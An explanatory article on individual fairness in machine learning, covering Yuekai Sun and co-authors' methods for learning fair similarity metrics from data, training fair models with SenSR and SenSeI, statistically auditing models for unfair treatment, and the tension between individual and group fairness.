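# Yuekai Sun on individual fairness: learning fair metrics, auditing models and correcting their outputs

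## What is individual fairness, and why was it thought impractical?

Individual fairness requires machine-learning models that score or classify people to treat similar people similarly. It is one of many formal definitions of fairness that researchers have proposed as lenders, police forces and courts have come to rely on such models. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gave it its standard mathematical form. For years afterwards, practitioners did not use it because nobody could say how to measure similarity for a given task.

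Yuekai Sun, a statistician at the University of Michigan, has worked on that gap with several co-authors, most often Mikhail Yurochkin, who was at IBM Research and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab when the first papers came out. Three others led the main papers, which Sun's *Curriculum Vitae* dates to 2020 and 2021. Debarghya Mukherjee, then in Sun's department, led the work on learning the similarity measure from data. Subha Maity, then Sun's doctoral student and now at the University of Waterloo, led the work on testing a model for violations, and Felix Petersen led the work on correcting a finished model's outputs.

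### The trouble with comparing groups

Most work on fair models concerns group fairness, which requires some statistic, such as an approval rate or an error rate, to be about equal across protected groups, such as races or genders. Individual fairness instead limits how differently a model may treat any two people, regardless of group. In *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, a report on a workshop of about fifty experts, Chouldechova and Roth (2018) explain that group fairness is popular because anyone can check it and it needs no assumptions about the data. However, its guarantees apply only to the average member of a group.

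*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example of how little equal approval rates between groups can guarantee. Take a population that is half black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women in each race. A model approves every black man and every white woman, and nobody else. Men and women each have a 50% approval rate, and so do black and white people, so the model passes tests on race and gender. Yet it rejects every black woman and every white man. Kearns and colleagues found milder versions of this pattern when they applied standard methods to real data.

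Dwork and colleagues had already described a worse case. A firm that does not want to hire from a minority can interview its members at the same rate as everyone else but deliberately choose the weakest candidates, then use their poor performance to justify not hiring from that group. Comparing group rates cannot reveal that the firm has wronged the strong minority candidates it passed over.

One response, from Kearns and colleagues, is to keep the group approach but require parity across a very large family of subgroups. This rules out the first example without any measure of similarity. The family cannot include every possible subgroup, because any imperfect model is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. Chouldechova and Roth judge that the approach still has the weaknesses of group fairness, but on a more limited scale.

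A second complaint is that the versions of group fairness conflict with one another. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, PPV the share of those labelled high-risk who reoffend, FPR the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high-risk, and FNR the share of reoffenders whom it labels low-risk. Then

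FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

In the Florida data that Chouldechova used, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. By the formula, a hypothetical tool with a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% in both groups would have a false positive rate of about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white ones. When reoffending rates differ like this, equalising two of the three quantities leaves the third unequal. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for numerical scores. They showed that three natural group criteria can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

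This second complaint seems a weaker reason to change definitions than the first, because it shows that one must choose among group criteria without showing that each is a bad choice. Individual fairness can itself conflict with group parity. Dwork and colleagues proved that it guarantees equal approval rates for two groups only when the groups are close together under the chosen measure of similarity. If most members of a minority are in a low-credit cluster far from everyone else, an individually fair model may show the better loan offer to almost no one in that minority.

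### The definition, and the missing piece

Write h for the model and h(x) for its output on a person with features x. The model is individually fair if, for every pair of people x1 and x2,

d_y(h(x1), h(x2)) ≤ L · d_x(x1, x2).

Here d_y measures how far apart two outputs are, and L is a constant that sets how strict the rule is. The fair metric, d_x, is a task-specific distance between people that is small when they differ only in ways irrelevant to the task. If the outputs are scores between 0 and 1 and L = 0.1, two people at a fair distance of 2 may receive scores that differ by at most 0.2. At distance 0 their scores must be identical, and at distance 10 or more the rule allows any two scores.

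Dwork and colleagues wrote the rule without L, as D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y), where M assigns each person a probability for every outcome and D compares those probabilities. Using probabilities matters for yes-or-no decisions because any hard cut-off gives different decisions to nearly identical people on either side of it. Under their rule, two applicants at distance 0.2 could have approval chances of 70% and 50%, but not 70% and 40%.

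Many models can satisfy the rule, including a useless one that gives everybody the same score. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the model with the smallest loss among those that obey the rule, and they show that a linear program can find it. A firm can also still choose whom to favour. Two lenders that share one measure of creditworthiness can both comply, even if one seeks out people with good credit and the other seeks out people with bad credit. Nearly all of the rule's ethical content is therefore in the metric, d_x.

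Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose one, in public and open to revision. They conceded that justifying access to such a metric was among the most challenging parts of their framework. Nine years later, Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* that they knew of no widely accepted fair metric for most tasks, and that practitioners had dismissed individual fairness for this reason. Chouldechova and Roth also point out that the approach seems somewhat circular, because defining the metric seemingly requires solving a non-trivial fairness problem first. For example, someone who can say how much a two-year gap in employment should count between two job applicants has already settled a good part of what fair hiring means. Chouldechova and Roth thought it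 unclear whether individual definitions of fairness could be made practical.

Even with a metric, the rule would have been hard to apply because it covers every possible pair of people, including pairs that no dataset will ever contain. Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *SenSeI*, call the original definition intractable because data cannot reveal violations confined to a set of people with zero probability, and because this kind of constraint is hard to enforce while training a model.

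### A distance that ignores a direction

Sun and co-authors call two people comparable, rather than similar, when they differ only in ways irrelevant to the task, since such people may differ a great deal in race or gender. To express this in numbers they mostly use a Mahalanobis distance, whose square is

(x1 − x2)ᵀ Σ (x1 − x2),

where the matrix Σ sets how much each direction counts. (Mukherjee and colleagues leave the square root off and call the squared quantity the metric.)

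Suppose two job applicants are represented by (5, 0) and (5, 3), where the first coordinate is a skill score and the second is a sensitive attribute that tracks gender. The ordinary distance between them is 3. Setting Σ = diag(1, 0) gives the first coordinate full weight and the second none. The applicants differ by (0, −3), so their weighted squared distance is 1·0 + 0·9 = 0, and the fair distance is 0. An individually fair model must therefore give them the same score. With Σ = diag(1, 0.25), the distance would be 1.5, and the sensitive coordinate would still count at half strength.

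In real data, sensitive information is often spread across several columns. A table without a gender column can still reveal gender if another column says "husband" or "wife". So Sun and coauthors work with a sensitive subspace, the set of directions in feature space that carry differences such as gender or race, and choose Σ to cancel all of it. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, find these directions by fitting a linear classifier that predicts the sensitive attribute from the other features. The classifier's coefficients form a vector, or several vectors if the attribute has many values, and the span of those vectors is the sensitive subspace. The method needs the sensitive attribute only at this stage, and only for some of the people in the training data.

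The recipe is easy to apply, but it has a drawback that doesn't show up in the toy example. A feature can predict gender and also be relevant to the job. The metric discards whatever part of that feature lies along the classifier's direction, including any information relevant to the job. FACE and EXPLORE, the two methods of Mukherjee and colleagues, start instead from examples of which people are comparable.

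### Training with the metric: SenSR

The 2019 paper also presents Sensitive Subspace Robustness, or SenSR, the training method that the later papers build on. SenSR is modeled on the correspondence study, in which an investigator sends out fictitious résumés that differ only in the name. In the best-known one, by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, résumés with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those with African-American-sounding names. Instead of swapping names by hand, SenSR searches for the comparable person on whom the model performs worst.

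Training repeats three steps on small batches of data:

1. For each person x with true label y, find the altered person x′ that maximises the model's loss on (x′, y) minus λ · d_x(x, x′)². Moves inside the sensitive subspace cost nothing, so the search can turn applicant (5, 0) into (5, 3) for free. A change in the skill score has a price.
2. Adjust the price λ. If the average squared distance moved exceeds a small budget ε, raise it; if the average falls short, lower it.
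3. Update the model to reduce its loss on the altered people instead of the original ones.

In effect, SenSR minimises the worst average loss over all datasets within a distance ε of the real one. The distance between two datasets is the least movement, measured by the fair metric, needed to turn one into the other. Yurochkin and colleagues call a model distributionally robustly fair if its worst average loss over these datasets stays below a chosen tolerance δ.

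This definition differs slightly from that of Dwork and colleagues. It concerns averages over a dataset, so it can miss a violation that affects very few people. It also mixes accuracy into fairness, because it compares the model's output on the altered person with the true label rather than with the output on the original person. A model that gives everyone the same score is perfectly fair under the 2011 definition but can fail this one. However, the new definition makes it possible to prove that fairness on the training data carries over to new data, and that SenSR finds a fair and accurate model if the chosen class of models contains one. The proof allows for a metric that is somewhat wrong, but the resulting error term does not shrink as the training set grows.

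Yurochkin and Sun followed it with SenSeI, which trains the model on the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the difference between its outputs for comparable people. This is closer to the original definition, and the user can choose how much accuracy to trade for fairness by setting a single weight, ρ.

Both papers use the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark with 45,222 complete records. The task is to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Yurochkin and colleagues built the sensitive subspace from the direction of a gender classifier and the raw gender and race columns; they trained no classifier for race. The results below are averages over ten random splits of the data. Balanced accuracy is accuracy averaged over the classes, so the quarter of people with high incomes count as much as the rest. Spouse consistency is the share of people whose prediction stays the same when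 "husband" becomes "wife" or the reverse, and the next column gives the equivalent share for changes to gender and race. The gender gap summarises the difference between men and women in how well the model recognises true cases.

| Training method | Balanced accuracy | Spouse consistency | Gender and race consistency | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.9% | 0.848 | 0.865 | 0.179 |
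| Sensitive subspace removed from the data | 82.7% | 0.868 | 1.000 | 0.145 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 0.807 | 0.841 | 0.082 |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 0.934 | 0.984 | 0.068 |
| SenSeI (ρ = 40) | 76.8% | 0.945 | 0.963 | 0.043 |

A result on real data illustrates the first complaint against group fairness. Adversarial debiasing, a group-fairness method, trains a model against a second one that predicts the protected attribute from the first one's output. It more than halved the gender gap, but the resulting model changed its prediction for a swapped spouse more often than an ordinarily trained model did.

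SenSR scored much higher on consistency but lost four points of balanced accuracy. Its gender and race consistency score is weak evidence, because the gender and race columns were put directly into the sensitive subspace. The paper gives more weight to spouse consistency, because the husband and wife columns were not added by hand. But the gender classifier had access to those columns, which nearly determine gender, so I don't think the spouse result shows much generalisation.

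Sun and co-authors have developed methods to obtain a metric, train a model with it, audit a model for violations, and correct the outputs of an existing model. This is their logical order, not the order of publication.

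## How can a fair metric be learned from data?

Mukherjee and colleagues assume that, in many areas, people agree about what is fair more than they disagree. If so, researchers can collect easy cases, such as two résumés that differ only in the applicant's name, and fit a distance that puts the two cases in each pair close together. They don't have to settle every hard case first. A model that treats nearby cases similarly should at least avoid the biases that people agree on.

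Their two methods, FACE and EXPLORE, both learn the matrix Σ of a Mahalanobis distance. Both assume that each person, word or text already has an embedding, a vector of numbers φ that represents it. These vectors usually come from a neural network, which tends to turn complicated patterns into straight directions that a Mahalanobis distance can leave out or include. FACE needs people to supply groups of comparable examples, while EXPLORE needs them to label pairs as comparable or not.

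### FACE: finding the directions to ignore

FACE, short for Factor Analysis of Comparable Embeddings, treats every embedding as a sum of three parts:

φ = Au + Bv + ε.

Here u holds the sensitive attributes, v holds the attributes that matter for the task, and ε is noise. The matrices A and B turn the attributes into directions in the embedding space. Nobody observes u or v. But the members of a comparable group have nearly the same v, so most of the variation within the group must come from u. The algorithm has three steps:

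1. Subtract each group's average embedding from its members. This removes what they have in common, including the relevant part.
2. Pool the results and find the k directions along which they vary most. The user chooses k.
3. Set Σ = I − QQᵀ, where the columns of Q are those k directions. This matrix deletes them and leaves everything else at full weight.

For example, suppose three comparable job applicants have a skill score and a sensitive coordinate of (5, 0), (5, 3) and (5, 6). Subtracting their average, (5, 3), leaves (0, −3), (0, 0) and (0, 3). All the variation is in the second coordinate, and deleting that coordinate gives Σ = diag(1, 0), the matrix assumed in the earlier example.

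Now suppose that someone carelessly groups the applicants (4, 0), (5, 3) and (6, 6), although their skills differ. The main direction becomes (1, 3)/√10, and Σ has the rows (0.9, −0.3) and (−0.3, 0.1). Two applicants who differ only by 3 in the sensitive coordinate are now at a squared distance of 0.9, the same as two who differ only by one point of skill.

### EXPLORE: learning from yes-or-no labels

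EXPLORE (Embedded Xenial Pairs Logistic Regression) does not need tidy groups. It assumes that a judge who looks at two examples calls them comparable with probability

2/(1 + e^d),

where d is their squared distance under the unknown Σ. The probability is 1 at d = 0, 0.54 at d = 1 and 0.09 at d = 3. EXPLORE then picks the Σ that makes the judges' actual labels most probable. A "comparable" label pulls a pair together and a "not comparable" label pushes it apart. The function it maximises is concave, so the search cannot get stuck on a solution that is only locally best. After each step, the algorithm adjusts Σ so that no squared distance is negative.

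Mukherjee and colleagues recommend FACE when people can supply large, homogeneous groups, because it uses all the information in them. Their main example is first names, since a résumé screener should treat all names alike. EXPLORE cannot make full use of a group larger than two, but it works better when people disagree or the pairs are noisy.

### How far off can the learned metric be?

For FACE there is a bound on the gap between the learned Σ and the ideal one, which deletes exactly the sensitive directions. (The gap is the largest difference that the two matrices can make to a vector of length 1.) With high probability, it is at most the sum of two terms. One comes from having limited data and shrinks like 1/√n as the number of comparable pairs n grows. The other is a bias that no amount of data removes:

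b = 1/(ratio − 1).

The ratio divides the variation along the weakest sensitive direction by the strongest variation from noise and leftover relevant differences within comparable pairs. b is 0.11 at a ratio of 10 and 1 at a ratio of 2. When b is 1, the bound is uninformative because two projections of this kind never differ by more than 1. The bound is somewhat pessimistic because noise that is equal in all directions raises b without tilting the learned directions. It also assumes that the user knows the right k.

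EXPLORE's error shrinks like 1/√n with no bias term. The proof of this apparent advantage assumes that the labels follow the formula above for some true Σ. It covers judges who make random mistakes around a correct metric, but doesn't show that the metric behind their answers is fair.

### Tests on words and incomes

The first experiment uses word embeddings, which are known to absorb stereotypes from their training text. The Word Embedding Association Test, which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published in 2017, checks whether one set of words (such as European-American names) is closer to pleasant words than another set (such as African-American names). It gives an effect size, and a p-value from reshuffling the words between the two sets.

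Mukherjee and colleagues gave FACE a single group of 1,200 popular baby names from New York City. For EXPLORE, they drew 50,000 random pairs of names as comparable and 50,000 pairs of one positive and one negative word as incomparable. They then ran ten tests with distances and angles computed under the learned Σ. Three tests cover harmless associations, such as flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones, and these associations all remained. The other seven cover unwanted associations by race, gender or age. The table shows how many of the seven were no longer significant at the 0.05 level.

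| Method | Unwanted associations no longer significant (of 7) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary distance | 0 |
| Two earlier debiasing methods | 0 each |
| FACE, k = 3 | 4 |
| FACE, k = 10 | 3 |
| FACE, k = 50 | 5 |
| EXPLORE | 5 |

The count does not rise steadily with k, so the choice of k matters, and the theory does not help in choosing it. More importantly, a non-significant result does not prove that an association is gone, because a test on a modest number of words can miss a real effect. Under EXPLORE, the link between science and male terms counts as removed because p = 0.06, yet its effect size is still 0.65, down from 1.05. FACE with k = 50 does better on that test, with an effect size of 0.30. No method removed the similar link between mathematics and male terms. Five of the seven tests compare sets of names, which are similar to the data used to learn the metrics, so the science result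 is better evidence that the approach works on other words.

The second experiment uses the Adult income data again and combines EXPLORE with SenSR, the training method described earlier. Balanced accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 82.9% for ordinary training, and spouse consistency was 0.966, compared with 0.848. SenSR with its hand-built metric had reached 78.9% and 0.934, so the learned metric appears to help a little. But most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers withheld the gender column from the classifier, and the figures fell to 78.9% and 0.933.

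This experiment used a rule instead of human judges to label pairs of people. A pair counted as comparable if the two people were of opposite gender and in the same income group, and as incomparable if their income groups differed. The researchers also removed the direction of a gender classifier from the learned Σ, much as SenSR's recipe does. The result therefore shows that EXPLORE can produce a usable metric from labels, but the experiment didn't test whether people agree enough to supply them.

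### Do people agree?

The studies that asked people give the premise mixed support. Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, described 200 Florida defendants to 20 Americans who said they had served on a jury. Each respondent rated every defendant's risk of reoffending on a five-point scale and decided whether to grant bail. Every respondent granted bail to at least 96.8% of the defendants they rated "extremely unlikely" to reoffend. For those they rated "extremely likely", the rate ranged from 0% to 76.5% across respondents.

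These jurors agreed about the easy cases and disagreed sharply about the hard ones, roughly as the premise predicts. The evidence is only indirect, though, because the researchers inferred that defendants were similar from equal risk ratings rather than asking the jurors to judge similarity. Much of the disagreement was also about how to treat a given risk, which a fair metric does not decide.

In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) showed 234 American graduates 14 pairs of real Maryland defendants. The defendants in each pair had similar criminal records, but a model had rated one low-risk and the other high-risk. Participants called this difference fair in 54% to 58% of ratings, depending on whether they also saw the defendants' race, sex or age. The variation between these conditions was not statistically significant.

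If people shared a firm sense that such defendants are comparable, most should have objected. But the near-even split is limited evidence that they lack this shared sense, because the records were similar but not identical (in one pair, one defendant had one conviction and the other had two), and a pooled rate can hide strong agreement that some pairs were fair and others unfair.

The same participants agreed much more about which features a model should use. Criminal history was accepted as an input by 91.5%, age by 35.5%, sex by 17.5% and race by 6%. They were most divided over age, and many who mentioned it argued that a younger defendant has more time left to reoffend. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a similarity measure for this task should ignore race but consider age and sex.

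This suggests that the premise holds better for features than for whole people. That favours FACE, which only needs someone to identify a kind of difference that should not count. EXPLORE needs people to judge particular pairs, and the evidence that they agree on such judgments is weaker.

Where communities do disagree, satisfying all of them can require much larger changes to scores than satisfying any one. Shah (2026) gives an example in *Elicited Adaptation* with four people whose scores are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One standard requires the first two people's scores to be within 1/6 of each other, and likewise the last two. Another requires the same of the middle two. Meeting either standard alone requires moving no score by more than 1/12. Meeting both requires a move of 1/4, three times as much, because the three limits together force the lowest and highest scores to be within 1/2 of each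 other. With n people, the factor can reach n − 1.

### Bias that the judges share

Unlike disagreement, a bias that all the judges share does not show up in the data. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, raises this objection against several metric-learning methods, including those of Mukherjee and colleagues. Averaging over many judges cancels random errors, but it does not remove the systematic biases about race and gender that people have, often without knowing it. The learned metric would then carry the bias into every model trained with it.

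Under EXPLORE's guarantee, more labels bring the learned Σ closer to whatever metric produced them, so if that metric is biased, more data yields a more exact copy of the bias. The Adult experiment shows how this could happen even without judges. Suppose an employer underpays a well-qualified woman. Her income label puts her with the low earners, so EXPLORE learns to treat her as comparable to low-earning men, not to the better-paid men who do the same job.

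Fleisher proposes pairing individual fairness with group-fairness tests, which can detect biases that appear only in the aggregate. This seems the best general reply, and it does not require abandoning learned metrics, but it is incomplete. If a model with a learned metric approves far fewer women than men, a group test will reveal the gap, but someone still has to decide whether the metric is biased or the applicants differ in relevant ways.

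*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) proposes a more direct check. The system asks a judge whether a sensitive feature, such as gender, should affect a particular comparison. If the judge says no, other judges make the same comparison with that feature removed or changed. If their answers differ from the original, the feature probably had an influence. Ilvento admits that this is not a complete solution, and it would miss a bias that works through a stand-in for gender, such as a career break.

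Asking people to judge less also helps. Someone who tells FACE that all first names are comparable has not judged anybody's merit, so prejudice has less chance to affect the metric. But the resulting metric is rigid. Fleisher describes a university that regards a black applicant with an SAT score of 1250 as similar to a white applicant with 1400, because of unequal access to test preparation and possible bias in the test. A metric that removes race altogether cannot make that adjustment, and counts the 150-point difference in full.

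In *Individual Fairness Revisited*, Yeom and Fredrikson (2020) start with an existing model and derive the tightest metric under which it is already individually fair, because judging a metric may be easier than building one. For a linear regression, this metric weights each feature by the absolute size of its coefficient, so anyone can see how much a postcode or an employment gap counts and object to it. The tightest metric is hard to compute for neural networks, so they instead add random noise to the inputs and average the model's outputs, which makes the averaged model fair under a metric chosen in advance.

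### Asking which of two people is closer

Judges may also find comparisons easier than numerical estimates. Few people could say that two job applicants are 0.35 apart, but many could say which of two applicants a third one resembles more. Ilvento builds a metric mostly from these comparisons, called triplet questions. The method picks one person as a reference point, uses triplet questions to sort everyone else by distance from that person, and then asks for numerical distances at only a few places in the ordering. For 1,000 people, sorting takes on the order of 10,000 triplet questions, and perhaps a dozen numerical questions are enough if an error of 0.1 is acceptable.

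The method estimates the distance between two people as the difference between their distances from the reference person. By the triangle inequality, this estimate can be too small but never too large, apart from the rounding error. An underestimate is safe because it only makes the fairness rule stricter. But two very different people can appear identical if they are equally far from the reference person, so the method combines several reference people and keeps the largest estimate for each pair. The main results assume a single judge, or judges who agree on everything, and answers that never contradict one another.

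Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, drop the numerical questions and allow mistakes. When a judge decides whether person i is more like j or k, they assume that

P(k is closer) = e^(d²(i, j)) / (e^(d²(i, j)) + e^(d²(i, k))),

where d is a Mahalanobis distance. If the squared distances to j and k are 3 and 1, the judge correctly picks k 88% of the time. If they are equal, the judge is guessing.

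The fitting problem is harder than EXPLORE's, because they look for a matrix that depends on only a few directions and their loss function is not convex, so ordinary gradient descent could converge to the wrong matrix. Their algorithm therefore starts from a rough estimate. To get it, the algorithm converts the answers into a random walk that visits distant pairs more often than close ones, estimates distances from the visiting frequencies, and recovers a matrix from those distances. Gradient descent then improves the fit. They prove that, after T steps with n people, the error is at most a constant times e^(−T) + 1/n, if the answers follow the formula and the data meet some standard conditions.

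Olson and colleagues tested the method on two synthetic datasets and three real ones, which covered employment, credit card default and diabetes. They trained a neural network with SenSeI and the learned metric, then measured its fairness with the audit value. This is the average ratio of the model's loss on altered but comparable inputs to its loss on the originals. The audit values under the learned metric and the true one differed by 0.14% to 0.60%.

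Those small gaps are weaker evidence than they seem. All the audit values were within 1% of 1, so the alterations hardly affected the trained models, and such models would score close to 1 under many metrics, including some wrong ones. The better evidence is that the learned matrix converged towards the true one in every setting.

However, the "true" metric was a random matrix, and a computer generated all the answers from the assumed formula, even for the real datasets. The experiments used about half of all possible triplets, or roughly 840,000 answers for the 120 people in each synthetic dataset. Human judges would need almost 1,200 hours to give that many answers at five seconds each.

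## How can an auditor test whether a model treats similar people alike?

Sun and co-authors audit a model by constructing close counterparts to real people, as investigators do in correspondence studies, and testing whether the model performs much worse on the constructed people than on the real ones. Even with a fair metric, an auditor can rarely check individual fairness by searching a dataset for comparable people whom the model treated differently, because few people in a table with dozens of columns have a close counterpart of another race or gender.

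### A test for a finite list of types

Xue, Yurochkin and Sun (2020) published the first version of this test in *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness*. It needs a finite feature space, meaning that everyone belongs to one of a fixed list of types, such as "white woman, over 45, no prior crimes". The auditor moves people to comparable types in whatever way raises the model's average loss the most, within a limit on the distance moved. With a finite list this is a linear program, so a computer can find the exact maximum. Xue and colleagues call the increase in loss the FaiTH statistic, short for Fair Transport Hypothesis. They get its confidence interval by recomputing it on many random samples smaller than the original, because the standard bootstrap, which uses full-sized samples, can fail here.

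Xue and colleagues audited a logistic regression that they had trained on the COMPAS dataset, although they describe their results as revealing bias in COMPAS. They set the distance between two people to 0 if they differed only in race or gender, and to infinity otherwise. The FaiTH statistic is then the share of people whom the model classifies correctly but would misclassify if their race or gender were different. It averaged 0.06 over 50 repetitions. The tolerance was 0.0365, the midpoint of several estimates of the share of American prisoners who are innocent. The lower end of the confidence interval averaged 0.05, so they rejected the hypothesis that the model was fair.

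The solution also shows where the model treats similar people differently. In one audit, the model correctly predicted that 50 men over 45 would reoffend, but it would have predicted the opposite if they had been women.

This test needs only the model's outputs, but a finite list is impractical for features such as exact income or a text embedding, which can take practically unlimited values.

### Searching for a counterpart whom the model treats worse

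Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference for individual fairness*, removed this restriction by adapting the search that SenSR uses in training. For a person with features x₀ and true label y, the auditor starts at x = x₀ and repeats

x ← x + η · ∇[ℓ(f(x), y) − λ · d_x(x, x₀)²].

Here f is the model, ℓ is its loss, η is a small step size, and the gradient ∇ gives the direction in which the bracketed expression increases fastest. As in SenSR, the loss term pushes x towards features on which the model does badly, and the penalty keeps x close to x₀ under the fair metric. After a fixed number of steps, the auditor divides the loss at the final x by the loss at x₀.

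For example, a model might give an 80% chance of approval to a qualified job applicant with a skill score of 5 and a sensitive coordinate of 0. If the search moves the sensitive coordinate to 3, the chance might fall to 70%. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer, so the loss would rise from 0.22 to 0.36, a ratio of 1.6.

Ideally the auditor would find the comparable person for whom the model's loss is highest, but a neural network's loss can have many peaks, and no practical search is guaranteed to reach the highest one. This matters more in testing than in training, because an auditor must know how the test statistic varies from sample to sample to control the rate of false accusations. The standard theory of that variation assumes that the search reaches the true maximum. Maity and colleagues therefore define the statistic as whatever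 the search finds after a set number of steps from the original person. Anyone who repeats the procedure gets the same number, and ordinary statistical theory applies to it. However, the test loses some power, because a search that stops early may miss unfair treatment.

### From ratios to a verdict

The audit value is the average of this ratio over the whole population. With n audit cases, the auditor computes the mean S and standard deviation V of the ratios, and then the test statistic

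S − 1.645 · V/√n.

This is the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the audit value. If it exceeds 1.25, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the model is fair. In large samples, the chance of a Type I error (declaring a fair model unfair) is at most 5% if the audit data are independent of the model. An auditor who wants an estimate rather than a test result can report the two-sided interval, S ± 1.96 · V/√n.

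Suppose the mean ratio is 1.40 and the standard deviation is 1.2. With 400 cases, the statistic is 1.40 − 1.645 × 1.2/20 = 1.30, and the auditor rejects fairness. With 100 cases, it is 1.20, which is too low to reject. With these values, the auditor needs at least 174 cases to reject fairness.

The threshold comes from the four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Maity and colleagues invert the fraction and allow a person's loss to rise to at most 1.25 times its original value. This is only an analogy, because the rule compares selection rates between groups, not individual losses. The test also averages over people, so a few people's losses can rise well beyond that limit without causing a rejection.

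A ratio of 1.25 also doesn't correspond to a fixed change in treatment. The loss doubles if a qualified applicant's approval chance falls from 99% to 98%, but rises by only 36% if the chance falls from 60% to 50%. Maity and colleagues offer a second version that is easier to interpret, which divides the error rate on the altered people by the error rate on the originals. With a limit of 1.25, a model with a 20% error rate on the originals could have an error rate of up to 25% on the altered people.

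### Audits of income and reoffending models

Maity and colleagues applied the test to four models on COMPAS and on the Adult income data without its race and gender columns. The first is an ordinary neural network. The second, "Projection", is the same network trained after deleting the sensitive subspace from the data. The third, "Reductions", is a group-fairness method by Agarwal and colleagues that constrains error rates to be about equal across groups during training. The fourth is SenSR. The figures are averages over ten repetitions.

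| Model | Adult: test statistic | Adult: times rejected | Adult: balanced accuracy | COMPAS: test statistic | COMPAS: times rejected | COMPAS: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 3.68 | 10 of 10 | 81.7% | 2.39 | 10 of 10 | 67.5% |
| Projection | 1.66 | 9 of 10 | 82.5% | 1.16 | 2 of 10 | 64.1% |
| Reductions | 5.71 | 10 of 10 | 80.0% | 1.76 | 10 of 10 | 65.2% |
| SenSR | 1.02 | 0 of 10 | 76.5% | 1.10 | 0 of 10 | 64.0% |

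On Adult, the ordinary network failed every time although it had no race or gender column, presumably because other columns carry the same information. SenSR always passed, but it had an advantage because its training metric and the audit metric were built by the same method, one from the training data and the other from the test data. The result shows that SenSR's training carries over to new people, but not that SenSR would pass under a different metric, such as one based on human judgments.

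Projection's failures on Adult are harder to interpret. A projected model cannot respond to changes along the directions it deletes, but those directions were estimated from the training data, while the auditor's were estimated from the test data. Some of the 1.66 may therefore reflect a mismatch between two estimates of the same subspace.

### Does group fairness work against individual fairness?

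On Adult, Reductions cut the average difference in error rates between men and women from 0.151 to 0.001, yet its test statistic was worse than the ordinary network's. The version of the statistic based on loss ratios is noisy, with standard deviations above 2 across repetitions. The version based on error rates is more convincing. It was 2.26 for the ordinary network and 3.28 for Reductions, with standard deviations of about 0.35. On COMPAS, Reductions improved both group and individual fairness but still failed the individual test.

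Xue and colleagues had found a conflict between group and individual fairness on COMPAS with other methods. Adversarial debiasing raised the FaiTH statistic from 0.06 to 0.18, and a method that reweights the training data raised it to 0.15. A third method scored 0.07, too close to the baseline to count. The reweighted model put a large coefficient on race, which helped to equalise the groups but gave different scores to people who differed only in race.

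So the conflict depends on the method and the data. Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, worked out when the conflict is unavoidable in one important case. They adjust a model's scores, with the smallest possible squared change, so that every group has the same distribution. They treat people as similar if their original scores were close.

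For example, suppose two groups are the same size, and one group's scores are spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.8 while the other's are spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.6. The best adjustment subtracts 0.1 from everyone in the higher group and adds 0.1 to everyone in the lower one. Two people from different groups who both had 0.5 now have 0.4 and 0.6. The distance between them was 0, so this breaks the usual rule no matter how large its constant L is. Xu and Strohmer prove that, under mild assumptions, such a conflict always occurs unless the groups' scores already had the same distribution.

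A looser rule can avoid it, such as one requiring that people whose original scores are within 0.05 of each other end up within 0.3. In the example they end up at most 0.25 apart, so the adjusted scores comply. Xu and Strohmer show that when full parity would break even the looser rule, some partial reductions in the group gap can still satisfy it, if the permitted difference in outcomes is larger than the distance that defines similarity.

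The proof takes the original scores as the measure of who is similar. If those scores are biased, two people who both score 0.5 may not be comparable, and giving them different scores may be fair. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues more generally that individual and group fairness do not conflict in principle and that the apparent conflict comes from applying the measures bluntly. This seems right for a metric that corrects for unequal opportunities, but the conflict can be real with one that simply ignores race.

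### What a pass means

Maity and colleagues write that their approach can certify that a model will behave fairly, but the 5% guarantee only limits the chance of failing a fair model. A model can also pass because the audit was too small, as in the 100-case example above. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares the hypothesis under test to a legal presumption, and the evidence needed to reject it to a burden of proof. In this test, the model is presumed fair. A regulator could reverse the presumption by requiring the upper end of the confidence interval to be below 1.25. In the 400-case example, the upper end is 1.50, so the model would fail.

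A model can pass even a large audit while using a protected attribute. Xue and colleagues used their test to choose among simplified logistic regressions. The one they selected in their main illustration had dropped gender but still used race, whose effect was small enough to stay within the tolerance.

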